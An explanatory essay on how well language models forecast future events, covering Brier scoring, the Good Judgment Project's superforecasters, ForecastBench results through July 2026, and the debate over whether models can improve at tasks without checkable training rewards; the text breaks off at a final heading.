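# Language model forecasting as a test of judgment without fast feedback

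## Forecasting questions, scores and superforecasters

Judgmental forecasting means putting probabilities on future events by weighing news, precedent and rough arithmetic, usually where past data are too thin for a statistical model. Language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, have become good at it. The Hindustan Times reported that in September 2026 a program built on them won a season of the Metaculus Cup, a forecasting contest in which people also compete. Some take results like this as evidence against the widespread claim that language models improve at tasks where a training program can check their answers but do poorly at other tasks. The strength of that evidence depends mostly on whether forecasting really lacks checkable answers in training, and on whether skill at contest questions carries over to questions that are settled very late or never.

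### Questions, deadlines and resolution

A forecasting question is a question about a future event with a deadline and written rules for deciding the answer. Its resolution is the official decision on the answer once the outcome is clear. In September 2023, for example, Metaculus, a website that hosts forecasting tournaments, asked whether the US House of Representatives would vote before 1 October on a Republican motion to remove the Speaker, Kevin McCarthy. *Large Language Model Prediction Capabilities* (Schoenegger and Park, 2023) reprints the rules. The answer would be Yes if, before the deadline, a Republican member introduced the motion and the House voted on it, whatever the result of the vote. The House voted McCarthy out on 3 October, after the deadline, so the question resolved as No. A forecaster who had put 90% on Yes because they saw the revolt coming got the same bad score as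 one who had put 90% on Yes for no reason.

A question can also resolve well before its deadline. *Approaching Human-Level Forecasting with Language Models* (Halawi, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a question about whether SpaceX's Starship rocket would leave the launchpad, intact and under its own power, before 1 May 2023. The question opened on 17 April and resolved Yes on 20 April. Questions about whether something will happen by a given date can usually resolve early only to Yes, so a sample of questions that resolved quickly will tend to contain too many Yes answers.

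The appeal of such questions as a test of language models is that nobody can answer them from memory. A model learns from a body of text that ends at some date, its training cutoff. If it answers an exam question correctly, the exam and its answer key may simply have been somewhere in that text. Schoenegger and Park proposed live forecasting as the way around this, because at the moment of the forecast even the people running the test do not know the answer. Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger, in *How well can large language models predict the future?*, give the same reason for building ForecastBench, a benchmark made of unresolved questions. Memory still helps indirectly, of course. A model that has absorbed how often incumbents lose or how often launches slip has something to start from, but so does a well-read person, and that kind of knowledge is part of forecasting. (Tests that use events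 already past need separate precautions against leakage, meaning information about the outcome that reaches the model anyway.)

### The Brier score and its floor

Most studies of forecasting use the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it did not), averaged over questions. Lower scores are better. A forecast of 80% scores 0.04 if the event happens and 0.64 if it does not. Answering 50% to every question scores 0.25, which researchers commonly use as the baseline for knowing nothing. Much of the older literature adds the squared differences for Yes and No together, which doubles the score on a yes/no question and gives a scale from 0 to 2. Halving those scores puts them on the same scale as the scores for language models.

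Suppose now that an event has a true chance of 70%. A perfect forecaster says 70%. Seven times in ten the event happens and the score is 0.09; three times in ten it does not and the score is 0.49. The average is 0.21. A slightly worse forecaster who says 80% gets 0.04 seven times in ten and 0.64 three times in ten, which averages 0.22. In general, for a true chance p and a forecast f,

expected score = p(1 − p) + (f − p)²

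The first term comes from the event's own uncertainty, and no amount of skill can reduce it. Skill affects only the second term, the squared difference between the forecast and the true chance, which is often tiny by comparison. Here it adds 0.01 to the first term's 0.21. Statisticians call the score "proper" because the second term is smallest when f equals p, so forecasters can't improve their score on average by exaggerating or hedging.

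The best (lowest) Brier score a forecaster can expect depends on the question. It is 0.25 for a coin toss and about 0.05 for an event with a 95% chance. A mediocre forecaster with easy questions can therefore score better than an excellent one with hard questions, so raw averages from different question sets are not comparable. To account for this, ForecastBench adjusts scores for difficulty, and Metaculus scores forecasters head to head on the same questions.

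The "true chance" is an idealisation, and Mellers, Tetlock and colleagues (2019) note in *Improving the Accuracy of Geopolitical Risk Assessments* that many people doubt whether one-off events have probabilities at all. For scoring, it is enough to treat the true chance as the best probability anyone could give with the information available. The floor is then lower for a forecaster who knows more, such as a member of McCarthy's staff who had counted the votes. Nobody knows where the floor lies for a real set of questions.

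### How many questions a comparison needs

The same example shows how hard it is to tell two good forecasters apart. When the event happens, the forecaster who said 80% beats the one who said 70% by 0.05. When it does not happen, the 80% forecaster loses by 0.15. So the worse forecaster gets the better score on seven questions out of ten, but the larger losses on the other three outweigh those gains.

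The difference per question averages 0.01 in favour of the better forecaster, with a standard deviation of about 0.092. The standard error of an average shrinks with the square root of the number of questions. For a difference of 0.01 to reach two standard errors, the usual rough threshold for taking a result seriously, a test needs (2 × 0.092 / 0.01)² questions, or about 340. But with 340 questions the expected result is right at the threshold, so about half of such tests would fall short of it. Detecting the difference four times in five takes about 680 questions.

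Larger errors take fewer questions to detect. Against a forecaster who says 90%, the difference grows to 0.04 per question, and 84 questions are enough for the same two standard errors. All of these numbers hold only if the questions are independent, and real questions often aren't. Forecasts on five questions about one war, or three about one central bank, will tend to be right or wrong together. Halawi and colleagues similarly warn that their standard errors probably understate the real uncertainty, because their data include several forecasts on each question at different dates.

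### Calibration and discrimination

A forecaster can fall short in two different ways. One is poor calibration, a mismatch between stated probabilities and how often such events happen. To check calibration, researchers group forecasts by their stated probability and compare each group with what happened. *Using prediction polling to harness collective intelligence for disease forecasting*, for example, checked whether about 20% of the forecasts made at 0.20 came true, 30% of those made at 0.30, and so on.

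Good calibration is easy to achieve, though. If 45% of the questions in a tournament resolve Yes, a person who answers 45% to every one is perfectly calibrated but shows no discrimination, which is the ability to give higher probabilities to events that happen than to events that don't. (Many papers call this "resolution", which has nothing to do with how a question resolves.) In the Murphy decomposition, the average Brier score equals the calibration error, minus a term for discrimination, plus a term that depends only on the share of questions that resolved Yes.

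A language model can be better calibrated than another and still be worse at judging which events will happen. In *Wisdom of the Silicon Crowd*, Schoenegger, Tuminauskaite and colleagues (2024) collected forecasts from twelve models on 31 tournament questions. Falcon-180B, an open model from the United Arab Emirates, had the best calibration, with an error of 0.027, but a middling Brier score of 0.21. OpenAI's GPT-4 had the best Brier score, 0.15, despite a calibration error nearly three times as large as Falcon's. GPT-4 was evidently better at judging which events would happen, though with 31 questions both measurements are rough.

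A general lean towards Yes or No can also improve or worsen a score, depending on the questions. The twelve models leaned towards Yes. Their forecasts averaged 57%, but only 45% of the questions (14 of 31) resolved Yes. By contrast, Pratt, Blumberg and colleagues (2024), using a different set of questions in *Can Language Models Use Forecasting Strategies?*, found that models tended to treat most events as unlikely. In many collections most questions resolve No, so that tendency can produce a respectable score without any insight into particular cases.

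### Superforecasters and the Good Judgment Project

The human standard in this field comes from four large geopolitical forecasting tournaments that IARPA, the US intelligence community's research agency, sponsored from 2011 to 2015. Five university teams competed to produce the most accurate probabilities. The Good Judgment Project, whose members included Barbara Mellers and Philip Tetlock, won by a wide margin each year.

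Mellers, Ungar and colleagues (2014), in *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament*, describe the project's first two years. The project recruited volunteers through professional societies, alumni associations and science blogs, and required a bachelor's degree and about two hours of psychological and political tests. The first year began with 2,246 people. The researchers randomly assigned some to take a 45-minute course in probabilistic reasoning, and some to work in teams rather than alone. Participants answered questions such as whether Silvio Berlusconi would leave office before 1 January 2012, and could revise their answers until the question closed, on average 102 days after it opened. At the end of the year, the project put the top 2% in five teams of twelve. They were the first superforecasters, a word that now means people selected for a record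 of unusually accurate forecasts in past tournaments.

With thousands of entrants, somebody will always finish at the top by luck. If the sixty had merely been lucky, their scores should have moved back towards the average in the second year. Instead they beat every other group by a wide margin. On questions that stayed open for at least a month, their forecasts scored 0.125 in the first week and 0.035 in the last, on the halved scale. Trained volunteers in ordinary teams scored 0.20 and 0.08 over the same periods, and untrained people working alone scored 0.23 and 0.13. The ordinary teams are the fairest comparison because the superforecasters also worked together, but some of the gap came from the superforecasters having teammates who were all from the top 2%.

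Mellers, Stone and colleagues (2015), in *Identifying and Cultivating Superforecasters as a Method of Improving Probabilistic Predictions*, found that this advantage held up two years in a row, across hundreds of questions and many topics. They credit cognitive ability and style, task-specific skills, motivation, and the stimulating environment of the elite teams. They conclude that superforecasters are "partly discovered and partly created". According to the Hindustan Times's account of the same paper, superforecasters distinguished events that would happen from those that would not as reliably 300 days ahead as regular forecasters did 60 days ahead. AI Impacts reports in *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project* that roughly 70% of superforecasters kept their status from one year to the next, with some slippage towards the average. About 2% would have kept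 it by luck alone.

Good Judgment, the company that grew out of the project and sells superforecasters' predictions, claims an even larger gap. *Superforecasters: A Decade of Stochastic Dominance* (2021) reports that users of the company's public site had larger average errors 30 days before a question resolved than superforecasters had at any point up to 300 days before. The company is evaluating its own product, but its result agrees in direction with the academic work.

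Two findings from the project matter for any later comparison with machines. First, the strongest behavioural predictor of accuracy was how often people updated their forecasts. A superforecaster's record over the life of a question therefore reflects diligence as well as judgment, and a model that answers once should be compared only with what people said on the same date. Second, rounding superforecasters' probabilities to the nearest ten percentage points made their scores measurably worse, so the difference between their forecasts of 60% and 64% carried real information. This rounding moves a forecast by at most five points, which by the formula above adds at most 0.0025 to the expected score of a forecaster whose original probability was exactly right.

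### Why a group's median usually beats its members

Studies usually compare models with a group forecast, most often the median (the middle value) of everyone's probabilities, which is much harder to beat than a typical person's forecast. Part of the reason is that, under the Brier score, the mean of a group's forecasts never does worse than its members do on average. The gain equals the variance of their forecasts. For example, if three people give 50%, 70% and 90% and the event happens, they score 0.25, 0.09 and 0.01, for an average of about 0.117, while the mean of their forecasts, 70%, scores 0.09. If the event had not happened, the mean would have beaten their average score by the same amount. The median doesn't have this guarantee, but one careless or absurd entry barely moves it, which is useful in a contest open to anyone.

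The rest of the benefit of averaging forecasts depends on forecasters making different errors. If one gives too much weight to the polls and another gives too much weight to the economy, their errors partly cancel. Averaging doesn't remove an error they all share, such as one they all picked up from the same misleading article. *Wisdom of LLM Crowds* (2026) cautions that a crowd's advantage over a randomly chosen member is often modest, and that the reputation of crowds may rest partly on selective attention to striking successes. This is a reasonable concern for groups of language models, which learn from heavily overlapping text and so may share errors.

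Even a weaker forecaster can improve a group's forecast if it makes different mistakes from the group. Halawi and colleagues built a forecasting system that scored 0.179 on their test questions, worse than the human crowd's 0.149, but the average of the two forecasts scored 0.146. In the *Silicon Crowd* experiments, GPT-4's score improved from 0.17 to 0.14 when the researchers showed it the human median and let it revise its answer. Averaging its original forecast with that median did better, at 0.13.

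A group's combined forecast may not beat that of its best member. The median of the twelve models scored 0.20, well behind GPT-4 on its own. But it is hard to know beforehand who the best member will be, and relying only on people with good records does not reliably give better forecasts. According to Halawi and colleagues, Metaculus found that combining the forecasts of all its forecasters consistently beat combining those of only the top five, ten or thirty.

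Averages also tend to be too close to 50%. If ten people each reach 70% from different pieces of evidence, the combined evidence justifies a forecast well above 70%, but their average is still 70%. The Good Judgment Project therefore took the geometric mean of its forecasters' odds and raised it to a power estimated from past data. For example, if everyone says 70%, a power of 2 raises the combined forecast to about 84%. The project's full method, which also gave more weight to recent forecasts and to people with better records, beat a control group's simple average by as much as 60%.

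### Results before ForecastBench

The first studies of language models as forecasters used models that are now several generations old. *Forecasting Future World Events with Neural Networks* (Zou, Xiao and colleagues, 2022) introduced Autocast, a set of 6,707 questions from three forecasting platforms with an archive of dated news articles. The best model answered 65% of the true/false questions correctly, compared with 92% for the human crowd and 50% for guessing. Schoenegger and Park then entered GPT-4 in a live Metaculus tournament from July to October 2023, giving it the background text for each question but no news search. On 23 yes/no questions, it scored 0.20 against 0.07 for the human median. That difference was statistically significant despite the small sample, but GPT-4's score was not significantly different from that of answering 50% every time. Halawi and colleagues added a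 scaffold, a program around the model that searched for news, prompted for forecasts repeatedly and averaged them. They also fine-tuned a model on successful forecasts. On 914 test questions, their system scored 0.179, compared with 0.208 for the best model without such help and 0.149 for the crowd. The "silicon crowd" study reported the first apparent parity, with no statistically significant difference between models and people: the median of twelve models scored 0.20 and the median of a human crowd 0.19, in a tournament that drew 925 forecasters. But with only 31 questions, the study could rule out only differences larger than about 0.08, more than twice the gap between Halawi's system and its crowd. The models' score was also the same as GPT-4's in the earlier tournament, while the human score was worse, at 0.19 rather than 0.07, on a different set of questions.

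## The claim that models fail where answers cannot be checked

The models in those early studies had learned mostly by imitating human-written text. A newer stage of training lets a model learn from its own attempts at a task, if a program can tell the good attempts from the bad. Programs can do this for mathematics and programming, and models have become very good at both. Some writers on AI expect progress to be slower, or to stop sooner, in areas where no program can grade the attempts. Forecasting seems a natural test of this, though how good a test it is depends on what is meant by an answer that nobody can check.

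### How training with checkable rewards works

For example, a model might be trained on a competition problem whose answer is 204. It writes perhaps eight solutions, which differ because it picks its words partly at random. A short program compares the last line of each solution with the answer key and gives 1 point for 204 and 0 for anything else. These points are a checkable reward, a training signal that comes from comparing the model's answer with a known correct one.

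If two of the eight solutions are right, the average reward is 0.25, so in one common version of the method the two right solutions count as +0.75 and the six wrong ones as −0.25. The training program then adjusts the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output, so that the word choices in the right solutions become slightly more likely and those in the wrong solutions slightly less likely. It does the same for many other problems. A problem that the model always solves, or never solves, leads to no adjustment, because every solution then has exactly the average reward.

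Nobody has to show the model a method. If checking a calculation twice leads to the right answer more often, the model learns to check twice more often. Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, calls this kind of training the major new stage of 2025 in a passage that Willison (2025) reprints. He notes that models trained this way started, without instruction, to break problems into intermediate calculations and go back and forth over them, which looks like reasoning to people.

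All of this takes a huge number of graded attempts. Karpathy, in *Verifiability* (2025), names three conditions that make them possible: the model can start a new attempt at any time, it can make many attempts efficiently, and some automatic process can reward each one. The AI researcher Jason Wei observes in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* (2025) that some tasks, such as sudoku, are much easier to check than to do. Other tasks are harder to check than to do. Anyone can propose a diet of bison and broccoli, but finding out whether it does people any good takes years. Preparation can make checking easier, though. A mathematics problem is trivial to grade with an answer key, as is a programming problem with good test cases.

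Wei lists five properties that make a task easy to train on: people agree on what a good solution is, checking takes seconds, a computer can check many solutions at once, the verdict closely tracks the quality of the solution, and solutions can be ranked as well as passed or failed. Forecasting questions have several of these properties. The resolution rules fix what counts as the right answer, and the Brier score ranks forecasts by how close they came. A computer can score a million forecasts in a moment, but only once the outcome is known, which may take months.

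Even after a question resolves, a forecast's score is a noisy measure of its quality. A correct solution always matches the answer key, but the better of two forecasts on an event with a 70% chance can easily get the worse score. Making more attempts at the same question doesn't help, because they are all scored against the same outcome. If an event with a true chance of 10% happens, every forecast of 60% scores better than every forecast of 10%. The noise averages out only over a large number of different questions.

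### Three strengths of the claim

The claim that models do badly without checkable rewards has at least three versions of differing strength. In the impossibility version, a model cannot become good at a task without checkable rewards for that task. In the slower-progress version, it can become good, but it improves more slowly than at tasks a program can grade. In the ceiling version, it becomes as good as skilled people and then stops improving.

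The claim that models cannot learn tasks whose answers cannot be checked is hard to attribute to anyone prominent. Wei's wording comes closest. Under his "verifier's law", the ease of training a model on a task is proportional to how checkable the task is. Taken literally, this means there is no way to train a model on a task that nobody can check at all. But Wei predicts that models will solve every task that is both solvable and easy to check, which doesn't imply that they will fail at the others. He expects only a "jagged edge", with models much smarter at checkable tasks.

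Karpathy's version of the claim is that models improve more slowly on tasks without an automatic reward. He thinks a model has to improve on these tasks by generalising from other training, which he says one can only hope will happen, or by weaker means such as imitation. He writes that progress on tasks with automatic rewards can go beyond the best experts, while many other tasks "lag by comparison", including creative and strategic tasks and those that combine knowledge of the world, context and common sense.

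Karpathy later added a second factor to the claim. In an interview published as *Sequoia Ascent 2026 summary* (Karpathy, 2026), he explains models' uneven abilities by both what can be checked and what AI companies care about. A language model cleaned up the transcript, so the exact wording may not be his. OpenAI's models improved a lot at chess between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, for example, and he attributes this to a large amount of chess data that somebody decided to add to the training text. Someone who saw only the scores might have mistaken the improvement for a general gain in intelligence, and a sudden improvement in forecasting could be misread in the same way.

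He also thinks that almost everything can be made checkable to some extent. For writing, he imagines a panel of language models as judges. He complains that models write bloated, awkward code even when it runs correctly, and suspects that training doesn't reward elegance, or doesn't reward it well enough. But he sees no fundamental obstacle to fixing this, so he is far from claiming that models can't succeed at such tasks.

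### Why models might stop at human level

The first of two separate arguments for the ceiling version is that a model that learned from human text can only be as good as the people who wrote it. In *AI is Not Normal Technology* (2026), oliviahelens says she has often heard this argument and rejects it. It is weak for forecasting anyway, because a model that had absorbed something like the average of many people's forecasts would already be better than most of those people.

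The other argument has nothing to do with training. The computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor, in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), predict that AI will not "meaningfully outperform trained humans" at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections, particularly when the humans work in teams and have simple automated tools. Their reason is that such events contain a great deal of irreducible error, meaning chance that no forecaster can remove, and that people are already close to the limit. If they are right, even perfect feedback in training would not get a model much further. (According to Prospect, they also think AI is likely to remain bad at predicting rare and surprising events such as revolutions. That is a separate claim, and a model could match trained people while both did badly at revolutions.)

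Models that match the best forecasters therefore don't disprove Narayanan and Kapoor's claim, because we would see the same result if the models had reached the limit and the people were already near it. Disproving the claim would require models to win by a meaningful margin, and it isn't clear how large that margin must be. Narayanan and Kapoor say they are unsure how much to allow for minor human weaknesses such as poor calibration.

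A small margin would also be very hard to detect. If skilled people assign a probability of 75% where a perfect model assigns 70%, a test needs about 1,340 independent questions for the model's advantage to reach two standard errors, far more than a typical tournament has. Models could be better than people by such a margin for some time before anybody could show it.

Oliviahelens calls the prediction that models will not outperform superforecasters baseless and "already being falsified". Her evidence is that models had passed the median member of the public and trailed superforecasters by about 20%, a gap she expected to close in about a year. But a model that trails superforecasters is no evidence against that prediction. She has a better point about human limits. She notes that people were stuck at about 40% accuracy in predicting the shapes of proteins until DeepMind's AlphaFold reached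 about 90%, so the apparent limit of the problem was only a limit of the people. However, AlphaFold learned from protein structures that laboratories had already determined. Its success shows that people can be far from the limit without knowing it, but doesn't show that a model can get past them without checked answers to learn from.

Scott Alexander takes the prediction more seriously. In *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* (2026), on his blog Astral Codex Ten, he calls it a great test case and says he has thought about it for a long time without finding a decisive refutation. He expects to have a good idea of the answer within a year and a decisive answer within two. In a follow-up post, *Does Forecasting Have Room At The Top?* (2026), he gives about a 70% chance that models will become much better than the best human forecasters.

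The follow-up responds to Daniel Reeves, who thinks the limit may be near. In 2010 Goel, Reeves and colleagues found that prediction markets' typical errors were only 3% smaller than those of simple statistical models on American football and 6% smaller on film revenues. If markets of motivated people improve so little on a simple formula, perhaps little improvement is possible. Alexander answers that sports leagues deliberately keep games unpredictable, using salary caps and drafts to even out the teams. In the football data, the markets' Brier score was only 0.04 better than that of always answering 50%. Metaculus's Pro forecasters, whom the site pays and selects for their strong records, beat that baseline by 0.13 on mostly geopolitical questions.

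This shows that the geopolitical questions were more predictable than football games, but not how much forecasts of them could still improve. Alexander uses analogies to estimate how much better than current forecasters an AI could be, for example with how far chess programs have surpassed the world champion. Suppose a market of good forecasters puts 50% on something that will happen. His three estimates imply that the best possible AI would give it 54%, 56% or 62% on average. He admits that the arithmetic is rough. Some readers of his draft objected that chess programs can practise on millions of games and forecasters can't. He replied that he was using chess only to estimate how far people are from the limit. Missing feedback matters for the separate question of whether anyone can train a model to reach that limit.

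### What "no feedback" can mean

People who say that a task has no feedback may mean that the solver doesn't have the answer when making the judgment, that nobody has answers to train on, or that no answer ever arrives. Often only some of these are true of a task.

| Task | Check available while judging | Checked answers for training | Answer arrives eventually |
|---|---|---|---|
| A chess move | Partly, by searching ahead | Yes, from millions of games | Yes, when the game ends |
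| Tomorrow's weather | No | Yes, from long daily records | Yes, the next day |
| An election | No | Some, from past elections | Yes, after the vote |
| A research direction | No | Few, and people dispute them | Partly, for the direction taken |
| A counterfactual policy question | No | No direct ones | Never |

A research direction may take years to succeed or fail, and even then nobody sees what the rejected alternatives would have produced. Counterfactual policy questions are even harder to check. For example, no event will settle whether unemployment would have been lower if a central bank had cut interest rates a year earlier, because the earlier cut never happened. Economists can still make better or worse arguments about it using models and comparisons.

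Like a forecaster, a student in a mathematics competition has to judge without seeing the answer. Kim's *Rethinking Verifiability* distinguishes tasks that the solver can check on the spot, such as a program that comes with its own tests, from tasks where only the trainer has the answers, such as competition mathematics. Training works in both cases. So although nobody knows who will win the next election, election forecasting can still provide feedback if a model can be trained on elections whose winners are already known.

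Kim also points out that a task can have checkable parts even when the whole can't be checked. A forecaster can't look up the result of next month's vote, but can check how many seats a party holds, what deadline applies under the rules, and whether the probabilities of the possible outcomes add up to 100%. A model that has learned to be careful about such things from mathematics and programming might forecast better. A research proposal also has plenty of checkable parts, which suggests that these tasks differ only in degree in how much of them can be checked.

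### How people learn judgment

Psychologists made a similar argument about human experts long before language models. Robin Hogarth, in *Educating Intuition* (2001), distinguished kind learning environments, where people get accurate and plentiful feedback on their judgments, from wicked ones, where the feedback is missing or misleading. As an example of misleading feedback, he describes a doctor who became famous for predicting which patients would develop typhoid. The doctor felt patients' tongues without washing his hands in between, so he infected them and made his own predictions come true. Karpathy's panel of language models could produce a similar problem for a model that learns to write. If the panel gives higher marks to text that merely sounds good, the model's marks will keep rising as it learns to produce such text.

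In 2009 Daniel Kahneman, known for studying experts' errors, and Gary Klein, known for studying their successes, described what they agreed on in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise*. They concluded that people acquire skilled intuition only if their environment contains regularities they can learn and they get enough practice and feedback to learn them. Firefighters can often meet both conditions, while long-range political forecasters generally meet neither.

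Each side of the debate about models is concerned with one of the two conditions. Wei and Karpathy focus on practice and feedback, while Narayanan and Kapoor focus on regularity, since by "irreducible error" they mean the part of the world that has no regularity.

Philip Tetlock's *Expert Political Judgment* (2005) is the classic evidence on political experts. Flahavan's *AI Forecasting is Quietly Reaching Human Expert Level* summarises it as showing that the experts weren't much good at prediction and that the confident pundits were the worst. This finding alone doesn't show which condition was missing. The experts might have failed because politics is mostly chance, or because they rarely had to face a clear record of their mistakes.

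The superforecasters' large and lasting lead over other volunteers shows that political events a few months ahead contain regularities that some people can use. It also suggests that fast feedback on forecasts is not essential. The superforecasters stood out after a single year of questions that stayed open for months on average, so they must have already had much of their ability, even if practice and good teams helped. Human judgment from other parts of life evidently carries over to forecasting to some extent, and it is reasonable to ask whether the same is true of models.

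### The argument from forecasting

The argument that forecasting refutes the claim has four premises. If all four are true, models have learned a skill for which they never had checkable rewards, so the impossibility version is false. Forecasting counts against the slower-progress version only if it improved about as quickly as mathematics and programming did, and there is no common scale for comparing their progress. Parity is not evidence against the ceiling version.

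1. *Live forecasting questions have no checkable answer in training.* When a model's training ended, the event had not happened. No company could have put the result in an answer key, by accident or on purpose. This is true however secretive the company is about its data. It leaves open whether training on resolved questions of the same type supplies much the same signal.

2. *Models improved quickly and now match the best people.* In a podcast that Bastani and colleagues quote, the statistician Nate Silver expected models to need 10 to 15 years to match top forecasters, while the economist Tyler Cowen expected one or two. Cowen seems to have been closer. Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* (2026) reports results that fit parity better than outperformance. Because that benchmark uses unresolved questions, its results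 avoid the main weakness of backtesting, which means asking models about past events while withholding later information. *AI forecasting in 2026* gives leakage as a reason to distrust claims of parity that rest on backtests. Alexander independently judges the best programs and the best people too close to tell apart.

3. *The improvement did not come from training on checked answers of the same kind.* The models that improved are mostly general-purpose products, and companies have obvious commercial reasons to spend their effort on programming rather than on forecasting tournaments. Astral Codex Ten cites a Metaculus estimate that a specialised forecasting scaffold adds only as much as nine months of progress in the underlying models. Most of the improvement since GPT-4 would then come from the models themselves. The likeliest explanation, on this view, is transfer, in which training on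 one kind of task improves performance on another. But Karpathy's chess example is a warning here, because people outside a company can't easily tell transfer from a decision to add the relevant data.

4. *Tournament questions demand the judgment that models are said to lack.* Someone forecasting the vote on Kevin McCarthy had to weigh the rebels' motives, the procedure of the House and the few days remaining. This is very close to Karpathy's list of what lags, which includes tasks that combine knowledge of the world, context and common sense. Some other questions demand much less. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* (2026) objects that the questions ForecastBench takes from forecasting platforms include whether Messi would score more World Cup goals than Ronaldo and whether July 2026 would be the warmest July on record. Sports databases and climate records can settle those, and Good Judgment says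 its clients bring it new geopolitical situations and problems with little data. The company has a commercial interest in the distinction, but anyone can check it by reading the questions.

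## ForecastBench and the comparison with superforecasters

Most of the evidence that models now match the best human forecasters comes from ForecastBench, which the Forecasting Research Institute has run since 2024. Good Judgment, the company that sells superforecasters' predictions, disputes the institute's conclusions. They disagree about whether the human forecasts are a fair standard and whether the questions test judgment. A more awkward problem is that the institute shows forecasters a market's forecast for half of the questions.

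### How a round works

*ForecastBench* (Karger, Chen and colleagues, 2024) describes a program that collects questions every night from nine sources. It takes market questions from four sites where people bet or make forecasts, including Metaculus and Polymarket, and writes dataset questions by filling in templates with numbers from public databases on subjects such as armed conflicts, share prices and economic statistics. One such question is whether the number of protests in Niger will rise by at least 10% by a given date. Forecasters give a single probability for each market question, but they answer each dataset question for up to eight dates, from a week to ten years ahead.

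The first round had 1,000 questions, half of them about pairs of events. Rounds now take place every two weeks and have 500 questions, again half about pairs. According to Bastani, Kučinskas and Reynolds in *Put your AI forecaster to the test on ForecastBench*, the program draws the questions ten days before forecasts are due and gives them to teams on the last day, which leaves too little time for a person to answer them all by hand. On the main leaderboard, teams may use any method built on language models, including web searches and combinations of several models.

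Every market question comes with the market price from the day the program drew the question. For a dataset question, forecasters get the current value of the statistic instead. A second leaderboard, Baseline, ranks models that have no tools and don't see the market prices.

The human forecasts come from July 2024, when 39 superforecasters and 500 members of the public answered 200 questions from the first round. Each superforecaster received 20 random questions and had nine days to answer them. About halfway through, the organisers let them read each other's forecasts and reasons, discuss the questions and answer additional ones. At least three superforecasters answered each question, and eight did on average. The score of their median forecast is the one that models have to match.

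### Comparing scores on different questions

The first comparison was easy to score because people and models answered the same 200 questions. Later models answer later questions, which may be easier or harder, so the institute estimates each question's difficulty and adjusts the Brier scores for it.

A market question's difficulty is the squared error of the market price on the day forecasts were due. If that price was 60% and the event happened, the market's error is 0.16. A forecaster who said 70% has an error of 0.09, and subtracting the market's error gives an adjusted score of −0.07. Someone who repeated the price gets zero, and a negative average means a forecaster beat the market.

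Dataset questions have no market price, so the institute estimates their difficulty from models that took part in several rounds. If those models typically scored 0.05 worse in one round than in another, the institute treats that round's questions as 0.05 harder. A new model that scored 0.17 in the harder round then ranks level with a forecaster who scored 0.12 in the easier one. The institute tested the method on simulated forecasters whose true ranking it knew. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026), a pseudonymous analysis of the benchmark, reports that rankings by adjusted score had a correlation of 0.91 with the true ranking, compared with 0.64 for rankings by plain Brier score.

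In March 2026 the institute also changed the scale on which it publishes results. Kučinskas, Bastani and Reynolds, in *Making Forecasting Scores Easier to Interpret*, define the new measure as

Brier Index = (1 − √Brier score) × 100

Perfect foresight scores 100, and answering 50% every time scores 50. For market questions, the institute first adds the market's average error back to the adjusted score, which also avoids taking the square root of a negative number. An index of 70.6 is what someone would score by giving a probability of 70.6% to everything that happens and 29.4% to everything that doesn't. It is not the percentage of questions a forecaster got right.

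Kučinskas and colleagues first claimed that the index was proper, like the Brier score, but later corrected this. The index rewards exaggeration on a single question. If an event has a 70% chance, a forecaster who says 70% gets an expected index of 58, while one who says 100% gets 70. This doesn't affect the rankings, because the institute converts each forecaster's average score rather than each question's score.

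New entries join the main leaderboard after 50 days, because their rankings change too much before then. The institute also has a preliminary leaderboard, which covers only dataset questions and which entries join after about ten days.

### Results from 2024 to July 2026

In the first results, the superforecasters were clearly ahead, scoring 0.096. The public's median scored 0.121, and the best model, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, scored 0.122. Without the market prices, the same model scored 0.136. Giving models recent news articles didn't help. The models were especially bad at questions about two events at once. With those questions included, the best model was OpenAI's GPT-4o, at 0.130. The superforecasters would have scored 0.076 if their separate probabilities for each pair were multiplied, as if the two events were independent.

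| Results published | Superforecasters | Best model or system |
|---|---|---|
| 2024, same questions | 0.096 | 0.122 (Claude 3.5 Sonnet) |
| October 2025, adjusted | 0.081 | 0.101 (GPT-4.5) |
| March 2026, adjusted | 0.086 | 0.103 (Cassi AI's ensemble and xAI's Grok 4.20) |

The superforecasters' score changed between October and March although they had made no new forecasts, so only scores in the same row are comparable.

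In October 2025, Bastani and colleagues estimated that the best models were improving by about 0.016 a year. Extending a straight line through the data, they projected that models would match the superforecasters' score in November 2026, with a 95% interval from December 2025 to January 2028. By March 2026, the same method gave a date of March 2027. Switching to the Brier Index then moved the date to May 2027 without any new data, because a trend that is straight on one scale is curved on the other. The 95% interval accounts for uncertainty in fitting the line but assumes that progress is linear.

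In March 2026, four Google DeepMind models ranked above the superforecasters on the preliminary leaderboard. By 13 April, only one still did. Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn't Measure (Yet)* took this as a sign that the lead had been noise. It also reported that on market questions the superforecasters had an index of 80.3, compared with 75.8 for the best AI entry, and calculated that the AI's error was about 50% larger.

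That percentage is less reliable than it looks because it depends on the average market error that the institute adds back. According to Dominus, this average rose by 37% between April and August as harder questions resolved. As a result, the superforecasters' index on market questions fell from 80.3 to 75.6, although none of their forecasts had changed. Using the August average with the same two adjusted scores from April would put the AI's error about 33% above the superforecasters'.

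AI systems matched the superforecasters on dataset questions in May 2026. In July the Forecasting Research Institute announced that several had probably reached parity overall. The top system came from Cassi AI, which combines forecasts from several models. It was also the first AI system to rank above the superforecasters on market questions. Entries from xAI and Google DeepMind were close behind, and 17 entries ranked above the superforecasters on the preliminary leaderboard. These results came from live questions. By contrast, *AI forecasting in 2026* describes a backtest in which a system scored 0.108 against the superforecasters' 0.111 on two ForecastBench rounds that had already resolved.

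The claim of parity is based on tests that found no statistically significant difference. The institute's p-value for Cassi's system is 0.41, meaning that if the system and the superforecasters were equally accurate, chance alone would produce a gap at least as large as the observed one 41% of the time. The p-values for the other systems were 0.16 and 0.15 for xAI's entries and 0.14 for Google DeepMind's. In a one-sided test, a p-value of 0.15 corresponds to trailing by about one standard error, so the usual 95% interval would run from a small lead for the AI to a deficit about three times the observed one.

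### Human forecasts from 2024

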